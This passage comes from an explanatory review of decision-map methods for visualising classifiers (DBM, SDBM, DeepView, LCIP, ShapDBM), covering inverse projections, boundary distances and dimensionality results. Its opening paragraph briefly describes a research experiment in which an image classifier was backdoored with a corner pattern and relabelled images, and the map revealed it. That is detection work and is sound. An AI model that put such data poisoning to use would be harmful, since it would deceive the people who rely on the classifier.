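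The maps also showed evidence of two kinds of attack. Schulz and colleagues added an adversarial image of a ship that the network classified as a car. On the map it sat in a small pocket of "car" inside the "ship" zone, and the images the inverse produced there still looked like ships. They also trained a network on clothing images after adding a small pattern to some of them and changing their labels. The network was still 90% accurate on clean images, so its accuracy did not reveal the tampering. On the map, some bags lay unexpectedly close to the trousers. The inverse images there showed bags with a pattern in one corner, which the network classified as trousers. The researchers already knew about the tampering, so the experiment shows that a map can contain the evidence, but not how often someone would notice it.

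*Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado dos Reis and Telea, 2023) compared all three methods and found that none was best on every measure. DeepView's layout depends on the classifier, which is a drawback when comparing two classifiers because a difference between their maps may come from the layout.

### A comparison of 28 projections

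Since DBM works with any projection, Rodrigues and colleagues tested which ones give good maps. They started with an easy task, telling T-shirts from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. They picked these two classes because a flat boundary can separate them. They trained four classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest (decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote), k-nearest neighbours and a convolutional network. All were at least 99.9% accurate. They then mapped each classifier with 28 projections, making 112 maps in total.

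Rodrigues and colleagues judged the maps by eye, looking for two compact zones with a smooth, nearly straight border. Most projections gave similar maps for all four classifiers, but a few, including two types of random projection, did not. The five best were t-SNE, UMAP, metric multidimensional scaling (MDS), and two less common methods, PLMP and Projection by Clustering.

Rodrigues and colleagues then applied these five to all ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, on which the random forest was 83.3% accurate and the convolutional network 90.8%. t-SNE and UMAP produced the most compact zones and packed the misclassified images most closely together. They recommend UMAP because it is much faster.

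This test favours projections that make classes look well separated, as t-SNE and UMAP tend to do. A projection can bend a flat boundary, so a curved border on the map may be correct. The expected result is also less certain for a random forest than for logistic regression, which has a flat boundary by construction. A random forest's boundary consists of many small steps even when the classes are easy to separate. Measuring the accuracy of all 112 maps would have tested the projections without assuming what the border should look like.

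### What islands of colour can mean

The ten-class maps contained many islands, small patches of one colour inside a zone of another. An island can have three causes:

- The projection has put an input among others that it does not resemble, so the island does not exist in the input space.
- Similar inputs belong to different classes, and the classifier separates them correctly.
- The classifier has made a mistake.

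Rodrigues and colleagues marked the misclassified test images with white dots to distinguish these causes. Dots in an island suggest that the classifier made mistakes there. Maps made with MDS and PLMP had many islands without dots, which could be either correct or errors of the projection. The method requires the true labels, which are not available for new data.

They therefore also looked for badly projected points without using labels. For each point, let A be its k nearest neighbours on the map and B its k nearest neighbours in the input space. The score is

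J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in either. If k is 10 and five neighbours are the same, J is 5/15, or 0.33. Rodrigues and colleagues set k to about a tenth of the dataset, removed the 15% to 20% of points with the lowest scores, and made the map from the rest. This removed many islands and smoothed the borders, while the overall shape of the zones stayed the same.

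The map can be correct at a point with a low score. On the a + b map of the XOR network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are each other's nearest neighbours, although in the input plane both are closer to the class-0 inputs. With k = 1 they score 0, so the filter would remove them first, even though the map colours both correctly.

### Showing the distance to the boundary

A point in the middle of a wide zone may still be close to a boundary, because projections stretch some regions and compress others. Rodrigues and colleagues tried three ways to estimate the real distance:

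- The image-based method finds the nearest pixel of a different colour and turns both pixels into inputs. It then repeatedly halves the line between them to find where the class changes.
- The nearest-neighbour method does the same with the nearest data point that the classifier puts in a different class.
- The adversarial method searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the answer.

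In the XOR network's a − b map, every pixel has the same colour, so the image-based method cannot give a distance, but the nearest-neighbour method can. The middle pixel stands for (0.5, 0.5), the nearest class-0 inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the class changes halfway to either, at a distance of 0.35. The distance therefore reveals a boundary that the colours do not show. At the ends of the map, the method gives 0.5 although the true distance is still 0.35, because the shortest path to the boundary does not lead towards a data point.

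Rodrigues and colleagues chose the nearest-neighbour method as the best compromise between quality and speed. They made pixels near a boundary brighter and found that most misclassified images lay in these bright areas.

The adversarial method was much slower and did not always find an answer. It gave tiny distances almost everywhere for the Fashion-MNIST network, and Rodrigues and colleagues concluded that this network was too fragile for the method to be useful. But the other two methods search only towards particular pixels or data points, so they can overestimate the distance, and the adversarial result may well be closer to the truth. A map can have wide zones even if a boundary runs very close to every image, as long as the boundary lies in a direction the map does not include.

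Benato, Grosu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop*, used decision maps to help people label data by hand. They combined these labels with automatic ones, retrained the classifier, and reported a significant improvement with little human effort. The automatic labels also contributed, so the improvement does not show how much the maps alone helped.

### The surface behind the map

Wang and Telea examined which part of the input space a decision map covers. They began with a dataset small enough to draw in full, consisting of three measurements for each of 100 iris flowers from two species. They trained six kinds of classifier on this three-dimensional data and ran each one on a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 points to find its true decision zones. They then drew the inputs corresponding to the pixels of a DBM, SDBM or DeepView map in the same space.

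With all three methods, these inputs formed a surface that passed through the cloud of flower data points and met the true boundary roughly at right angles. The border on the map is the curve where this surface crosses the true boundary, so most of the boundary does not appear on the map.

DBM and SDBM produced smooth surfaces that missed some of the flowers. DeepView's surface was rougher and connected the flowers more closely. The maps captured some general features, such as whether a classifier's boundary was smooth. But the decision tree had two separate zones for one species, and only the DBM map showed both.

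With more than three inputs, nobody can draw the surface, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the points spread locally:

1. Take a point's 120 nearest neighbours.
2. Use PCA to find the share of their variance along each principal component.
3. Starting with the largest, count how many components are needed to exceed 95% of the variance.
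4. Average this count over all points.

For example, if the shares were 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, the count would be three. The count is two for the XOR inputs, taken together as one neighbourhood, and falls to one after projecting them to one dimension and back.

Wang and Telea applied this to five datasets of 5,000 points each. Three contained artificial clusters that spread equally in every direction. The other two were smartphone motion-sensor recordings and MNIST handwritten digits. The table gives the estimate for the original data and for the same data after it is projected and mapped back.

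| dataset | inputs | data | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clusters | 10 | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| clusters | 30 | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| clusters | 100 | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| motion sensors | 561 | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| MNIST | 784 | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

The exact values are uncertain. The estimate for the 100-dimensional clusters should be 100, and earlier studies put MNIST between 13 and 33. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain the drop from 53.33 to 6.02 or less.

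A map can have values above 2 and still cover only a surface, because 120 neighbours can spread over several folds, much as a crumpled sheet of paper looks three-dimensional from a distance. To check this, Wang and Telea repeated the estimate for the pixels of 500 × 500 maps. For DBM and SDBM it was exactly 2 almost everywhere. For DeepView it averaged 2.20, with a peak of 9 near some data points. When they sampled two of the areas with high estimates more finely, the estimate also fell to about 2.

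### Whether the result is obvious

Wang and Telea argue that the output of an inverse projection need not be a surface, even though its input has only two coordinates. In 1890, Giuseppe Peano described a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, and similar constructions exist in higher dimensions, so an inverse projection could in principle fill the input space. They add that the existing methods are complicated enough that nobody knew how close their outputs came to flat pieces, and that the same measurement can test future methods.

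The reply is correct for continuous functions in general. But DBM, SDBM and DeepView build their inverses from steps that can only stretch, bend or crease a surface, so the conclusion needed no experiment for these methods. The number of coordinates does not determine how rough the surfaces are or how closely they follow the data, so the measurements are more useful for comparing those properties.

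A space-filling map would also have too few pixels. If each input can take ten values, six inputs have a million possible combinations, four times the number of pixels in a 500 × 500 map. Any readable map of a large classifier has to leave out most of the input space, so the choice of surface matters.

### Smoothness against precision

Wang and Telea (2025), in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, added three more inverse projections. Two of them, iLAMP and RBF, estimate each input from nearby data points and reproduce the data exactly. The third, iMDS, uses geometry to reverse MDS projections. They also changed the estimate of dimensionality to count every component with at least 1% of the variance. By this measure, the MNIST data themselves had a dimensionality of 20.04.

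| method | mean squared error on MNIST | dimensionality after projection and back |
|---|---|---|
| DBM | 0.037 | 4.71 |
| SDBM | 0.053 | 2.47 |
| DeepView | 0.029 | 7.60 |
| UMAP with iLAMP | 0 | same as the data |
| UMAP with RBF | 0 | same as the data |
| MDS with iMDS | 619,000 | 28.68 |

High dimensionality is not good in itself, since the images that iMDS reconstructed from MNIST were essentially noise. The scores of iLAMP and RBF are also less impressive than they look, because a surface can pass exactly through 5,000 points and still miss nearly everything between them. Away from the data, the pixels of both methods again formed surfaces.

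The error of iMDS comes from its assumption that distances on the map equal distances in the input space. The method measures the distances from a pixel to data points on the map and calculates the input from them. Blumberg, Wang and colleagues (2025), who describe an extended version in *MultiInv*, compare it to satellite positioning, which calculates a location from distances to known points. If the map distorts distances, the answer depends on which data points iMDS uses. From the middle of the XOR network's a + b map, for example, the reference points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) are at distances of 1, 1 and 0, which give the input (0, 1). Using (1, 0) in place of (0, 1) gives the input (1, 0). iMDS picks its reference points at random, so its surface is full of noise. Blumberg and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as others when the projection preserves distances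 well.

Wang and Telea found a trade-off among the remaining methods. Smooth surfaces miss some of the data, while surfaces that stay close to the data tend to be rough. With iLAMP, the surface for the iris dataset broke into separate triangles. Rough surfaces make a map misleading because they can cross a flat boundary many times. The maps of logistic regression made with DeepView and iLAMP had complex borders, although the real boundary is flat. Wang and Telea therefore prefer DBM, SDBM and UMAP with RBF.

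A smooth map may still show the wrong structure. In this study, DBM used MDS to project the iris data, and none of the six methods showed both of the decision tree's separate zones. DBM's earlier success in showing both zones therefore depended on the choice of projection.

They also tested projections to more than two dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose to 25, the reconstruction error fell and the dimensionality of the result increased, but this dimensionality levelled off below that of the data. Projecting to only two dimensions is therefore just part of the problem, and a better inverse projection would still help.

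### Moving the surface with LCIP

If a map can show only one surface at a time, a user could at least choose where it goes. Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026), in *LCIP* (loss-controlled inverse projection), make this possible by storing what the projection loses:

1. An encoder network turns each input x into a code z of 16 numbers.
2. A decoder network reconstructs x from its position on the map, y, together with z.
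3. A third network tries to predict y from z. Training rewards the encoder for making this prediction fail, so that z holds only information that is missing from the map.
4. For pixels without a data point, the program interpolates z from the surrounding points.

The result so far is an ordinary inverse projection. To move the surface, the user chooses a source position s on the map and a target input. If Δz is the difference between the target's code and the code at the source, the input for a pixel p becomes

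Dec(p, z_p + α K(p, s) Δz)

where Dec is the decoder and z_p is the interpolated code. K equals 1 at the source and falls towards 0 with distance, following a bell curve of width σ. The user sets α with a slider. Positive values pull the surface towards the target, and negative values push it away.

The a − b map of the XOR network discards a + b, so let z = a + b − 1. Interpolation gives z = 0 everywhere, which produces the map with one class. If the user chooses the middle of the map as the source and (1, 1) as the target, then Δz = 1. Once α exceeds 0.5, the surface crosses the boundary a + b = 1.5, which the fixed map missed, and a class-0 zone appears in the middle of the map. At α = 1, this zone extends 1.18σ to either side.

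On real datasets, Wang and colleagues measured a dimensionality of about 2 without any control, as for other methods, and about 3 when they combined the surfaces for 50 values of α. Each map is still a single surface, so the user has to compare several maps and remember what changed between them.

Each new position also needs a new map. Wang, Grosu and Telea, in *Computing fast and accurate maps for explaining classification models*, note that existing methods need more computation as the number of pixels grows, and that one map can take tens of seconds to tens of minutes, too long for interactive use.

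The LCIP paper gives one example of a decision map, for a small network that sorts artificial three-dimensional data into six classes. Pulling and pushing the surface revealed how the network classified inputs on either side of its original position. In the user study, participants edited pictures of animals, so it did not test whether moving the surface helps people understand a classifier. All 15 made a dog smile by choosing a smiling dog as the target, but the same approach generally did not work for a cat. When asked which pictures were real, participants were right only 39.67% of the time, partly because they mistook small natural flaws for signs of a generated image. This shows that LCIP can produce realistic inputs, which matters because how a classifier labels unrealistic inputs is of less interest.

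Users may also find it hard to predict what the slider will change. For the digits, the map position determined which digit appeared and z determined the handwriting style, but position and z could control different features with other data or another projection.

### ShapDBM and projecting explanations

A projection of photographs may group them by colour or brightness, even if neither has much effect on the classifier's output. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) therefore projects Shapley values instead of the data. A Shapley value measures how much one part of an input contributes to the output. It is the average change in the output when that part becomes known, taken over different sets of other parts already known. The inverse projection still maps points back to full inputs, because the classifier requires them.

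For the XOR network and the input (0, 1), the Shapley value of a is the mean of two changes in the average output. If b is unknown, learning a changes nothing, because the average output is 0.5 either way. If b is known, learning a raises the average output from 0.5 to 1. The mean of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25. The same calculation gives a and b a value of 0.25 each for both class-1 inputs and −0.25 each for both class-0 inputs, so a projection of these values separates the classes perfectly.

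The map is still only 50% accurate, no better than the a − b map. The two class-1 inputs average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do the two class-0 inputs. An inverse with the smallest squared error therefore returns (0.5, 0.5) at both positions. The original network puts that point in class 1, so the map shows both class-0 inputs as class 1. Shapley values can bring together inputs that are far apart, and the inverse then returns their average, which may belong to another class.

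Watkin and colleagues compared maps made from the data with maps made from Shapley values. CIFAR-4 is a subset of CIFAR-10 with four classes.

| dataset | classifier's accuracy | map accuracy, data | map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The gain on SVHN is large. The map made from the data was so fragmented that a reader might have blamed the classifier, even though it was 95.3% accurate. On CIFAR-4, the Shapley values separated the classes more clearly, but the map was slightly less accurate. For example, a large cluster of aeroplanes had no matching "aeroplane" zone on the map. This may be the same problem as in the XOR example, especially since the reconstructed images did not resemble the originals.

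Watkin and colleagues argue that poor reconstructions don't matter, because the map is meant to show the classifier's behaviour, and inputs further from the data reveal more of it. This is reasonable for someone exploring how a classifier handles unusual inputs. But someone who wants to know where it separates real photographs of aeroplanes and ships will learn little from how it labels blurred shapes.

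The SVHN map also showed separate zones for light and dark versions of the digits 3 and 7, similar to the double clusters that Rauber and colleagues had found. Watkin and colleagues reduced the images of these two digits to outlines and trained a network on the result. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, twice the gain that Rauber and colleagues got by converting all the digits. The comparison is hard to interpret, because choosing which images to convert requires knowing which digits they show. If the test images of 3s and 7s were outlines too, the network could use the conversion as a clue.

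Computing the Shapley values for SVHN took about 21 hours. A map made from 10,000 of the images took about three hours and had a map accuracy of 86.2%, slightly higher than the full version's.
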